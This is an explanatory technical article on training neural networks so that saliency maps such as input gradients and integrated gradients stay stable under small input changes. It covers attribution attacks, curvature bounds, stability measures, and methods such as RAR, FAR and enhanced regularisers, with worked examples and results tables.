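# Training methods that make saliency explanations more robust

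## Why saliency maps are unstable and what training can change

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, gives each feature of an input a score for how much it influenced a neural network's prediction. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the map is usually shown as a heat map beside the picture. A pathologist might use one to see which part of a tissue image led the network to label it "malignant", and might even use it to choose a biopsy site.

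That kind of use assumes that two nearly identical images with the same label have nearly the same map. This assumption often fails for networks trained in the ordinary way. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed images too slightly for a viewer to notice. The predicted label stayed the same, but the highlighted region moved elsewhere in the picture. Explanation stability (or robustness) is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. Researchers have since tried to increase it by training networks differently, with extra penalties in the loss, altered training images, smoother activation functions, different learning rates, noise, or evolutionary search.

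### The input gradient and integrated gradients

Most of this work uses two attribution methods. Write $f(x)$ for the network's score for the class it predicts, usually the logit, which is the raw output before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The simplest saliency map is the input gradient, or vanilla gradient:

$$\phi_{\text{VG}}(x) = \nabla_x f(x).$$

The $i$-th entry of the saliency map is the rate at which the score rises as feature $i$ increases. Computing the whole map takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

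A gradient describes the function only right at $x$, so it can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the activation function $\max(z, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$, but the function goes flat at $x=1$. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore zero, and the only feature gets no credit for the rise.

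Their alternative, integrated gradients (IG), starts from a baseline input $u$, for images typically an all-black one, and averages the gradient along the straight line from $u$ to $x$:

$$\phi_{\text{IG}}(x; u) = (x-u) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_x f\big(u + \alpha(x-u)\big)\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the one-variable case the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and the attribution comes out at 1, the full change in output. This holds generally: IG scores always add up to $f(x) - f(u)$, a property called completeness. In practice a sum replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the price at 20 to 300 gradient calls per map.

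### What an attribution attack does

An attribution attack searches for a small input change $d$ that alters the map as much as possible without changing the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues formulate this as maximising the dissimilarity between the maps of $x$ and $x+d$, subject to no pixel moving by more than $\epsilon$ and the predicted label staying the same. Their attack uses a differentiable proxy for dissimilarity, such as the drop in the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map. It takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the dissimilarity, clips the image back inside the bound after each step, and returns the image whose map changed most among those that kept the original label. They ran 300 steps on each of 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset.

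An attacker can also aim for a particular map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, minimised

$$\|h(x+d) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x+d) - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the saliency map, $h^t$ the map the attacker wants, $g$ the network's full vector of outputs and $\gamma$ a weight. They gave a picture of a dog the saliency map of a cat, and in another case made the map spell out a sentence announcing the manipulation. The median change in the output vector was around $10^{-3}$. So the attack does not depend on a loose reading of "same prediction": the class probabilities barely move either.

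Ghorbani and colleagues argue that attribution methods work correctly even when their maps are unstable. The gradients at $x$ and $x+d$ each correctly describe the network's sensitivity at that point, and the two maps differ because the network responds to different pixels at the two points. If that is right, the way to make the maps more stable is to change the network.

### Curvature

The size of the effect follows from a Taylor expansion. For feature $i$,

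$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+d) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}(x)\, d_j + \dots$$

Collecting the second derivatives in a matrix $H$, the input Hessian, and dropping the higher-order terms gives

$$\nabla f(x+d) - \nabla f(x) \approx H d.$$

The map changes by the Hessian $H$ times the input change. A linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$ has $H = 0$, so its input-gradient map is $w$ at every input. Only non-linear models can have unstable maps, but non-linearity also makes deep networks useful. Training therefore has to lower curvature around the data without making the model linear.

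For larger moves, the change in the gradient is the integral of the Hessian $H$ along any curve from $x$ to $x+d$. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that if the Frobenius norm of $H$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds some $H^*$, the map cannot change by more than $H^*$ times the length of the curve.

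A single neuron shows what the curvature depends on. Let $f(x) = s(w^\top x)$ with activation function $s$. The gradient is $s'(w^\top x)\,w$, so for a nearby input $x'$

$$\|\phi_{\text{VG}}(x') - \phi_{\text{VG}}(x)\| = |s'(w^\top x') - s'(w^\top x)|\;\|w\|.$$

The mean-value theorem bounds the difference of slopes by $\sup|s''|$ times $|w^\top(x'-x)|$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds that last factor by $\|w\|\,\|x'-x\|$. Putting these together, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, get

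$$\|\phi_{\text{VG}}(x') - \phi_{\text{VG}}(x)\| \le \sup_z|s''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|.$$

There are two ways to tighten this: an activation function with less curvature, or smaller weights. Their version for integrated gradients is

$$\|\phi_{\text{IG}}(x') - \phi_{\text{IG}}(x)\| \le \Big(\sup_z|s'(z)|\,\|w\| + \tfrac12 \sup_z|s''(z)|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-u\|\Big)\|x'-x\|.$$

The first term contains no curvature, so reducing curvature does not remove it. IG multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so an IG map shifts a little with the input even in a linear model.

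The gradient of a single neuron always points along $w$, and only its length varies. Every feature's score therefore grows or shrinks by the same factor, and a normalised map, which is what people normally look at, does not change. The single-neuron bound identifies the right quantities, but it does not cover changes in a map's pattern, which require at least two neurons with different weights.

The instability grows with the dimension of the input. Ghorbani and colleagues show that for the single neuron the relative change in a feature's score is proportional to $w^\top d$. If $d$ moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, $w^\top d$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With $n$ weights of equal size and $\|w\| = 1$, that is $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical size is only $\epsilon$.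 The worst direction therefore changes the score about 55 times as much as a typical random one for a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 input values, and about 390 times as much for a 224×224 colour image. These factors should not be taken literally for real networks, but Ghorbani and colleagues did find small CIFAR-10 images harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

For a single neuron, the input direction that most disturbs the saliency map also changes the score, so an attack on the map would also be an attack on the prediction. In deeper networks, the direction that most disturbs the map can differ from the one that most disturbs the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues prove this for a simple two-layer case. They also measured the angle between the two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that they can be orthogonal. A network can therefore resist attacks on its predictions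 and still have fragile maps.

### Two neurons

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = s(x_1) + s(x_2)$ and move the input from $(0.05, -0.05)$ to $(-0.05, 0.05)$.

With $s = \text{ReLU}$ the output is 0.05 at both points. Only neuron 1 is active at the first point, where the gradient is $(1, 0)$, and only neuron 2 is active at the second, where the gradient is $(0, 1)$. The map therefore turns by 90 degrees, moving all the attribution from one feature to the other. Integrated gradients from a baseline at the origin also switch features, going from $(0.05, 0)$ to $(0, 0.05)$.

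Softplus, $s(x) = \frac1\beta \ln(1+e^{\beta x})$, is a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as the parameter $\beta$ grows. Its slope is $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$ and its second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. If we replace ReLU with softplus, the output is again the same at both points, because the function is symmetric in its two inputs.

| Activation | Gradient before | Gradient after | Turn | Top feature |
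|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° | changes |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 89° | changes |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.38, 0.62) | about 27° | changes |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 3° | changes |

The Hessian approximation works well in the softplus case. At β = 10, the diagonal entries of $H$ are 2.35 and the others are zero. The input change is $(-0.1, 0.1)$, so $Hd$ predicts a shift of 0.235 in each partial derivative, and the actual shift is 0.245. The cap of $\beta/4 = 2.5$ on the second derivative limits the shift to at most 0.25.

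For ReLU the approximation fails completely. The Hessian is zero at both points, so $Hd$ predicts no change, even though the move crosses the kinks at zero, where all of the curvature is. This is also a problem for attackers, because an attack by gradient steps needs the second derivative. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both replaced ReLU with softplus to compute their perturbations, then tested them on the original ReLU network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) avoids the replacement by differentiating the log-probability of the class instead of its logit. This gives a ReLU network a non-zero second derivative, though the kinks still contribute nothing to it.

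Smoothing shrinks the turn from 90 degrees to 3, but the last column of the table shows that the top feature still changes in every row. The smoother function brings the two scores closer together, but their order still changes. Smoothing is therefore a large improvement for people who read a map for its overall pattern, but it doesn't help those who only read off the most important feature.

### Measures of stability

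How much a training method helps therefore depends on what is measured. The basic definition of stability is not in dispute. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) follows earlier work in defining it as the similarity of explanations for similar inputs. But there is no agreed way to measure it. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on metrics for explanations, sorted them into 41 groups, and found no standard protocol and no consensus on which metrics to use. Five measures recur in the work on training, though whether any of them tracks the quality of an explanation is a separate question.

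Top-$k$ intersection is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring features that two maps share. In the two-neuron example with $k=1$, it is zero in every row. Two unrelated maps over $n$ features share about $k/n$ of their top features by chance, but authors seldom report this baseline with their results.

Kendall's rank correlation compares the whole ordering. It is the share of feature pairs that the two maps put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, so it runs from 1 (identical ranking) to −1 (reversed). *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports both measures for one photograph of a windflower under attack. For an ordinarily trained network, the top-1000 intersection was 0.1% and Kendall's correlation was 0.26. For two networks trained with the paper's method, the figures were about 59% and 0.67 for one and 60% and 0.70 for the other.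 An intersection of 0.1% is a single shared pixel, which is below chance for any image of fewer than a million pixels. The ordinary network's correlation was still clearly positive, as the attack had displaced the top pixels but left much of the remaining order in place.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two saliency maps patch by patch. Values near 1 mean the maps are closely similar. Bhusal and colleagues add Gaussian noise to an image, keep only the noisy versions with the same predicted label, and compute SSIM between the saliency maps of the clean and noisy images. They call this input-side stability.

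Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, proposed it together with sister measures that use the change in the input or in the network's internal representation. In the form that Bhusal and colleagues use,

$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

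where $z$ is the vector of logits, $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and the division in the numerator is entry by entry. Lower is more stable. A map that changes a lot while the logits hardly move scores badly, which is the intention. The floor $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero when the logits do not move at all, as in the two-neuron example, but the numerator has no such floor, and features with scores near zero can dominate it.

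Mehrpanah and colleagues measure attribution sensitivity. They scale the saliency maps for the original and changed inputs to length 1, then search for the input change within a bound that moves the maps furthest apart. For maps at an angle $\alpha$, the distance is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, which is 0 for identical directions and 2 for opposite ones. The 90-degree ReLU turn gives a distance of 1.41, and the softplus turn at β = 10 gives 0.48. The search also subtracts a penalty for changes in the log-probabilities to keep the prediction close to the original.

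How to read a reported gain also depends on whether the measure describes typical or worst-case disturbances. SSIM under Gaussian noise describes the effect of a typical small disturbance, while attribution sensitivity and top-$k$ intersection under attack describe the worst disturbance found. Random disturbances are much milder than the worst one, so a model can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. Even random changes can alter a saliency map substantially. When Ghorbani and colleagues shifted every pixel up or down at random by 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Their deliberate attacks did far more damage. Worst-case figures can still overstate stability, because an attack may fail to find the worst change.

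### Retraining the network or smoothing the map

A user who wants steadier maps does not have to retrain anything. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input $N$ times and averages the gradients:

$$h(x) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \nabla f(x - \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Smoothing the map leaves the network, its predictions and its accuracy unchanged. SmoothGrad usually averages over $N$ = 10 to 50 noisy samples, according to Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), so each map needs that many passes. They proposed a faster substitute that computes the map from a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, using only one forward and one backward pass. For a one-layer network, they prove that the substitute equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples of a particular, nearly Gaussian noise. In the two-neuron example, averaging the ReLU gradient at $(0.05,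 -0.05)$ over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.17 gives about $(0.61, 0.39)$, close to the $(0.62, 0.38)$ that softplus gives at β = 10. Both kinds of smoothed map held up much better against attack than plain maps, even when the attacker targeted the smoothed map directly. However, the group acknowledged in its 2020 follow-up that averaging over inputs does not give complete protection.

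Post-hoc smoothing leaves the network itself as erratic as before. The smoothed map describes an average over a neighbourhood, or a different network with softer activations, while the original network still makes the predictions. A comparison by Mehrpanah and colleagues shows how different the softened network can be. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With ReLU throughout, it reached 77% accuracy and an attribution sensitivity of 0.61. When they replaced the activations after training and used the altered network for the predictions as well, sensitivity fell to 0.00 and accuracy to 10%, which is chance level. When they made the same replacement before training, so that the weights could adapt to it, accuracy was 75% and sensitivity 0.10. Smoothing only the map, as in the 2019 method, would not lower accuracy, but at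 a similar smoothing strength the map would describe a network that performs at chance.

Training for stability changes $f$, and therefore every gradient later computed from it. The extra computation happens only once, during training, and plain input gradients then benefit without any averaging. Users can also run SmoothGrad on a network trained for stability. However, training requires access to the data and the means to train, which users of someone else's model often lack.

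### What training for stability costs

Lost accuracy is the drawback that matters most to the person deploying the model, and the size of the drop varies widely between methods. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to raise the prediction loss, causes one of the larger drops. In the experiments of Bhusal and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on clean Imagenette images from 96.3% to 70.8%. Other methods raise accuracy above the ordinary baseline, as shown in the same table of Mehrpanah and colleagues that contains the collapse to 10%. A stability figure is nearly useless without an accuracy figure, because a network that has learned nothing can have a very stable map.

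The easiest way to compare training times is to count passes through the network. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass and one backward pass to the weights. Adversarial training adds a forward and a backward pass for every step of its inner attack, and Bhusal and colleagues used 40 such steps per batch on CIFAR-10. A penalty on the input gradient needs a backward pass to the input, then a second backward pass through the first to compute how the weights affect that gradient. According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, training with explicit curvature penalties takes about four times as long as usual. Nobody penalises the exact Hessian for large images because that would take one backward pass per input pixel, as Dombrowski and colleagues note in their 2020 work.

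Memory use also grows, because differentiating through a gradient means keeping the intermediate results of both the forward pass and the first backward pass. Mehrpanah and colleagues name this memory overhead and the computing time as the main obstacle to using explicit penalties and adversarial training on large models.

These methods also add settings to tune. A penalty has a weight, adversarial training has a bound on the perturbation, and softplus has β. Each interacts with the learning rate, which the user already has to choose. Trying five values of one extra setting takes five training runs instead of one, and published training times generally cover only the selected run.

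## Penalising the worst change in integrated gradients

A direct way to stabilise saliency maps is to run an attribution attack during training and penalise the resulting change in the attributions. Chen and colleagues did this in 2019 with Robust Attribution Regularization (RAR). For each training image, RAR searches for the nearby image whose attributions differ most from the original's, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce that difference. Several later papers used RAR as the baseline to improve on.

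### The objective

RAR minimises the average over the training data of

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x,\epsilon)} \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big\|_1,$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $\theta$ the weights, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, and $N(x,\epsilon)$ the set of images in which no pixel differs from $x$ by more than $\epsilon$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. The attribution inside it, $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$, is integrated gradients with two changes. The baseline is the original image $x$ instead of a black one, and the function is the loss with the true label held fixed instead of the class score. Each entry is one pixel's share of the change in loss between $x$ and $x'$.

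The penalty is related to the saliency map because attributions along consecutive parts of a path add up. If we go from the black image to $x$ and then to $x'$, the total attributions are the map of $x$ plus $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$. So the penalty exactly measures the change in the loss's saliency map, as long as we compute the map of $x'$ along this bent path. People normally compute it along the straight line from the black image to $x'$, which can give a different map.

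The penalty can be much larger than the change a user would see in the usual map. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ with the baseline at the origin, moving from $(1,1)$ to $(1.1,0.9)$ changes the usual map from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.495,0.495)$, a total change of 0.01. The attribution between the two points is $(0.095,-0.105)$, whose absolute values sum to 0.2, so the penalty is 20 times the visible change. The penalty can also be smaller than the visible change, because the straight line from black to $x'$ passes through regions far from $x$, where the penalty has no direct effect.

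### Why the absolute size matters

By completeness, the entries of $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ add up to $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$. If we replace the absolute size with a plain sum and set $\lambda=1$, the objective becomes

$$\ell(x) + \max_{x'}\big[\ell(x')-\ell(x)\big] = \max_{x'}\ell(x').$$

This is ordinary adversarial training, which is therefore a special case of RAR. Chen and colleagues point out that it controls attributions only weakly, because large attributions of opposite sign cancel in the sum.

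The two-neuron ReLU network from the previous section shows the extreme case. If we treat its output as the loss, the attribution for the move from $(0.05,-0.05)$ to $(-0.05,0.05)$ is $(-0.05,0.05)$. These entries sum to zero, so adversarial training does not penalise the move, even though all the attribution has shifted from one feature to the other. RAR does penalise it, because the absolute values of the entries sum to 0.1.

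A sum can never exceed the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|\ell(x')-\ell(x)| \le \|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1.$$

Making the right-hand side small also limits how much an attacker can raise the loss, so RAR should make predictions more robust even without an adversarial term. Adversarial training gives no similar guarantee for attributions.

Chen and colleagues tested two versions. IG-NORM is the objective above. IG-SUM-NORM combines the sum and the absolute size, which gives

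$$\max_{x'\in N(x,\epsilon)}\Big\{\ell(x') + \beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1\Big\}.$$

This is adversarial training plus an attribution penalty of weight $\beta$.

RAR reduces to a penalty on the input gradient, an idea that Drucker and LeCun published in 1992, when the sum that approximates the integral treats the whole path as a single segment. The attribution is then $(x'-x)\odot\nabla\ell(x)$, and its largest absolute size is $\epsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$. The penalty depends on how the gradient changes between $x$ and $x'$ only if the sum uses more segments.

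### The one-layer case

For a one-layer model, taking the absolute size makes no difference. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and the loss be $g(-y\,w^\top x)$, where $g$ is non-negative, differentiable, non-decreasing and convex. The logistic loss is an example. Write $z=-y\,w^\top x$, $\Delta=x'-x$ and $\delta=-y\,w^\top\Delta$. The gradient always points along $w$, so each pixel's share of the loss change is proportional to $w_i\Delta_i$, and the absolute size is

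$$\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1 = \frac{g(z+\delta)-g(z)}{\delta}\,\sum_i|w_i\Delta_i|.$$

The fraction is the slope of the straight line between two points on the graph of $g$. Because $g$ is convex, this slope is greatest when $\delta$ is greatest. The sum is greatest when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$. Setting $\Delta_i=-y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\epsilon$ achieves both, and makes both $\delta$ and the sum equal to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. These cancel and leave $g(z+\epsilon\|w\|_1)-g(z)$. Adding the prediction loss $g(z)$, with $\lambda = 1$, gives

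$$g\big(-y\,w^\top x+\epsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

This is the adversarial training loss for the same model. It is also soft-margin training, because an example must be on the correct side of the boundary by an extra $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ to get the same loss as before, and a smaller margin is allowed but raises the loss. At the worst $x'$, every pixel's change increases the loss, so no contributions of opposite sign cancel.

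Chen and colleagues conclude that robust predictions and robust attributions coincide for one-layer models. The result is a useful check on the objective, but it provides little evidence about deep networks, because the normalised input-gradient map of a one-layer model is already stable.

### One training step

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, each training step starts from a random image $x'$ within 0.3 of $x$ in every pixel. The inner search then takes 40 steps of size 0.01. Each of these steps approximates the attribution with 10 segments, uses the gradient to move $x'$ in the direction that increases the attribution's absolute size, and clips $x'$ to stay within 0.3 of $x$. For IG-SUM-NORM, the search maximises the loss at $x'$ plus the weighted size of the attribution.

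Once the search finds an $x'$, the weight update holds it fixed. It recomputes the attribution with 50 segments, differentiates the whole objective with respect to the weights, and takes an ordinary optimiser step.

An attribution already contains gradients, so both stages need second derivatives. RAR computes attributions for the loss rather than the logit, so these derivatives are not all zero even for a ReLU network.

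The published settings allow a count of the gradients per batch. The totals for RAR leave out the gradient of the prediction loss itself.

| Dataset | RAR, inner search | RAR, weight update | RAR, total | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 × 10 = 400 | 50 | 450 | 41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 × 10 = 200 | 50 | 250 | 21 |
| GTSRB and Flower | 7 × 5 = 35 | 50 | 85 | 8 |

RAR needs about 11 times as many gradients as adversarial training, and each gradient needs an additional backward pass through it. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by using fewer segments in the search, which they found to be the slowest part. They trained the robust MNIST networks for 100,000 steps and the ordinary one for 25,000, so a whole run takes about 45 million gradients for RAR, 4 million for adversarial training and 25,000 for ordinary training.

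### Results in 2019

Chen and colleagues used four small image datasets. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) have 28×28 greyscale images, and the networks for them had two convolutional layers. GTSRB has German traffic signs at 32×32 pixels, and Flower has 17 kinds of flower at 128×128. They used a small ResNet for GTSRB and Flower.

To test stability, they ran the top-$k$ attack of Ghorbani and colleagues on integrated-gradients maps, with the same perturbation bounds as in training: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, and 8 on the 0–255 scale for GTSRB and Flower. Each attack took 100 steps, or 50 on GTSRB. Because results varied with GPU computation, they attacked every image three times and kept the result with the lowest rank correlation. They counted only correctly classified images. In the table, $k$ is 1,000 for Flower and 100 elsewhere, and "attacked accuracy" is the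 accuracy under a separate attack on the predictions.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Top-k intersection | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 46.6% | 0.18 |
| | Adversarial | 98.4% | 92.5% | 62.6% | 0.24 |
| | IG-NORM | 98.7% | 81.4% | 71.4% | 0.28 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.3% | 88.2% | 72.5% | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 0.46 |
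| | Adversarial | 85.7% | 73.0% | 46.1% | 0.63 |
| | IG-NORM | 85.1% | 66.0% | 59.2% | 0.62 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.4% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 0.67 |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 98.6% | 21.1% | 54.2% | 0.68 |
| | Adversarial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 68.9% | 0.75 |
| | IG-NORM | 97.0% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 0.76 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 95.7% | 77.1% | 74.0% | 0.77 |
| Flower | Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.50 |
| | Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% | 0.78 |
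| | IG-NORM | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% | 0.76 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% | 0.80 |

Both versions of RAR gave much more stable maps than ordinary training, but the improvement over adversarial training was smaller. Adversarial training alone accounts for about 80% of the rise in top-$k$ intersection from the ordinary network to IG-SUM-NORM on Flower, about three quarters on GTSRB, and about 60% on MNIST. Fashion-MNIST is the only dataset where most of the rise comes from the attribution penalty.

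Chen and colleagues describe their models as consistently better than adversarial training in attribution robustness. This is true of IG-SUM-NORM, but IG-NORM has a slightly lower rank correlation than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and Flower.

The attacked accuracies fit the inequality above. IG-NORM has no adversarial term, yet it raised attacked accuracy on MNIST from 0% to 81%. IG-SUM-NORM lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. The Flower figures are imprecise because the test set has only 136 images, so each one counts for 0.7 points.

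The same networks also had more stable plain input-gradient maps than ordinary networks. On these maps, IG-SUM-NORM did better than adversarial training on three datasets but worse on Fashion-MNIST, where its top-$k$ intersection was 54.9%, compared with 58.4% for adversarial training. Its largest lead on integrated gradients had been on Fashion-MNIST, so that lead depends on the attribution method.

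The training did not work well. When training on MNIST stopped, the prediction loss was typically around 1, but the attribution penalty was still between 10 and 20. Deeper networks trained erratically, which Chen and colleagues link to the second derivatives. Training failed to converge if $\lambda$ or $\beta$ was too large. The team tried 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and kept the value that gave the most stable attributions.

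They also varied the number of segments in the weight update for IG-NORM on MNIST, from 10 to 100. The top-$k$ intersection moved up and down without a trend, from 71.4% at 50 segments to 59.7% at 100, although more segments approximate the integral better and so should improve the results or leave them level. The published result uses 50 segments, and with 100, IG-NORM would have been worse than adversarial training on both stability measures. The scatter looks like variation between runs, and it is larger than IG-NORM's 9-point lead over adversarial training on this dataset.

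### Tests and replacements in 2020

Chen and colleagues did not test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) did so in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, training a 20-layer ResNet with the released IG-NORM code and its default settings. IG-NORM gave the most stable maps in their comparison but only 49.5% accuracy. Adversarial training reached 82.9%, and the paper's own method, a penalty on input curvature, reached 81.2%.

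Wang and colleagues attacked the maps at four strengths and combined the results into one score per measure, with a maximum of 3 for top-$k$ intersection. Dividing that score by 3 gives the average intersection. For integrated gradients under the top-$k$ attack, it was 66% with IG-NORM, 34% with adversarial training, 35% with the curvature penalty and 28% with ordinary training. IG-NORM's low accuracy, 49.5%, makes it hard to tell how much of its advantage is real. Wang and colleagues found IG-NORM sensitive to the initial weights and slow to converge, and the 49.5% came from their best attempt, though better settings might have helped.

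IG-NORM took 0.44 hours per pass through the data, compared with 0.24 for adversarial training with 30 search steps and 0.18 for the curvature penalty. The methods differ less in time than in the number of gradients they compute, presumably because a GPU can process all the points on a path together.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, kept the inner search but replaced the quantity it maximises. They show that IG-NORM is one case of a general objective, in which the user can choose any differentiable attribution method and any smooth measure of dissimilarity. Their own choice compares the ordinary maps of $x$ and $x'$, both computed from a black baseline, and penalises

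$$\tfrac12\big(1-r[\mathrm{IG}(x'),\mathrm{IG}(x)]\big),$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two maps. This removes the mismatch between the bent and the straight path. It also ignores a uniform rise or fall in all the scores, which does not alter a normalised map.

The correlation penalty does not bound the change in the loss, and the results show that maps can be stable even when predictions are not robust. Without an adversarial term, the network's top-$k$ intersection on MNIST was 76%, but its accuracy under attack was 0.0%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, intersection rose from 8% to 91% and ordinary accuracy hardly changed (89.1% to 88.4%), while accuracy under attack stayed near zero. A second version with an adversarial term raised accuracy under attack on MNIST to 77.1%. On CIFAR-10, both versions greatly lowered ordinary accuracy, from 89.9% to 73.7% without the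 adversarial term and to 72.2% with it.

Ivankay and colleagues report better stability than IG-SUM-NORM on the three datasets where they had figures for both. However, they copied the IG-SUM-NORM figures from the 2019 paper instead of rerunning the method, and their attack was different, with 7 steps and other values of $k$. Even the ordinary GTSRB network scored very differently in the two tests, with a rank correlation of 0.19 in theirs and 0.68 in Chen and colleagues'. The comparison with adversarial training is more reliable, because Ivankay and colleagues ran both methods themselves. On GTSRB, their version with an adversarial term reached 84% intersection, compared with 72% for adversarial training.

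### The enhanced regularisers

In December 2020, Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, proposed a more detailed penalty. They had two complaints about RAR. It treats a given change in attribution the same on an important pixel as on an unimportant one, and it considers only the true class. From their own observations they name three causes of fragile maps:

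- A pixel has a high attribution for a wrong class.
- The map for the true class is spread evenly over the image instead of being concentrated on a few pixels.
- A small change to the image alters the scores of low-attribution pixels more than those of high-attribution pixels.

A contrastive term addresses the wrong-class attributions and the evenly spread map. It takes the integrated gradients of the perturbed image for the true class and for the most probable wrong class, and turns each map into a probability distribution over pixels with a softmax. Calling these $P_{\text{true}}$ and $P_{\text{wrong}}$, and the uniform distribution $U$, the term is

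$$L_{\text{contrast}} = \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{true}}),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Minimising it flattens the map for the wrong class and concentrates the map for the true class.

For a map with scores $a_i$, $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(a))$ equals the logarithm of the average of $e^{a_i}$, minus the average of $a_i$. For small scores this is about half their variance, so the term rewards variance in the true-class map and penalises it in the other. If the scores go into the formula unscaled, the divergence is tiny, because they attribute a class probability and so add up to at most 1. For example, if 100 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image score 0.01 each and the rest score zero, the divergence is about 0.000006, which is negligible beside a typical prediction loss.

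The answer to the third cause is a weighted penalty on changes. Let $A$ be the map of the original image and $\nabla A$ its change under the perturbation. Sarkar and colleagues divide the pixels into a set $P_1$, where the change has the opposite sign to the original score, and a set $P_2$, where the signs agree:

$$L_{\text{change}} = \sum_{i\in P_1}|\nabla A_i| + \sum_{i\in P_2}|A_i\,\nabla A_i|.$$

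The formula counts a change in full if it weakens a pixel's score, and in proportion to the original score if it reinforces it. This does not quite match the paper's wording of the cause, because weighting by the original score pushes change away from high-attribution pixels and onto low-attribution ones, which is the imbalance the paper criticises. The formula fits better with another of the paper's stated aims, protecting the scores of the most important pixels.

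The full training loss is the prediction loss at the perturbed image plus both terms, each with weight 1. The inner search is the same as in IG-SUM-NORM with $\beta=1$. It leaves out the contrastive term because computing a second map at every search step would take a lot of computation.

Sarkar and colleagues also claim that their loss is a surrogate for the adversarial training loss. Their proof assumes that $L_{\text{contrast}}$ is never negative. But this term is meant to make the wrong-class map uniform, and when the map is uniform, the first divergence is zero and the whole term is zero or negative. The proof therefore fails in the case they are aiming for. The method still includes adversarial training in practice, because it computes the prediction loss on perturbed images.

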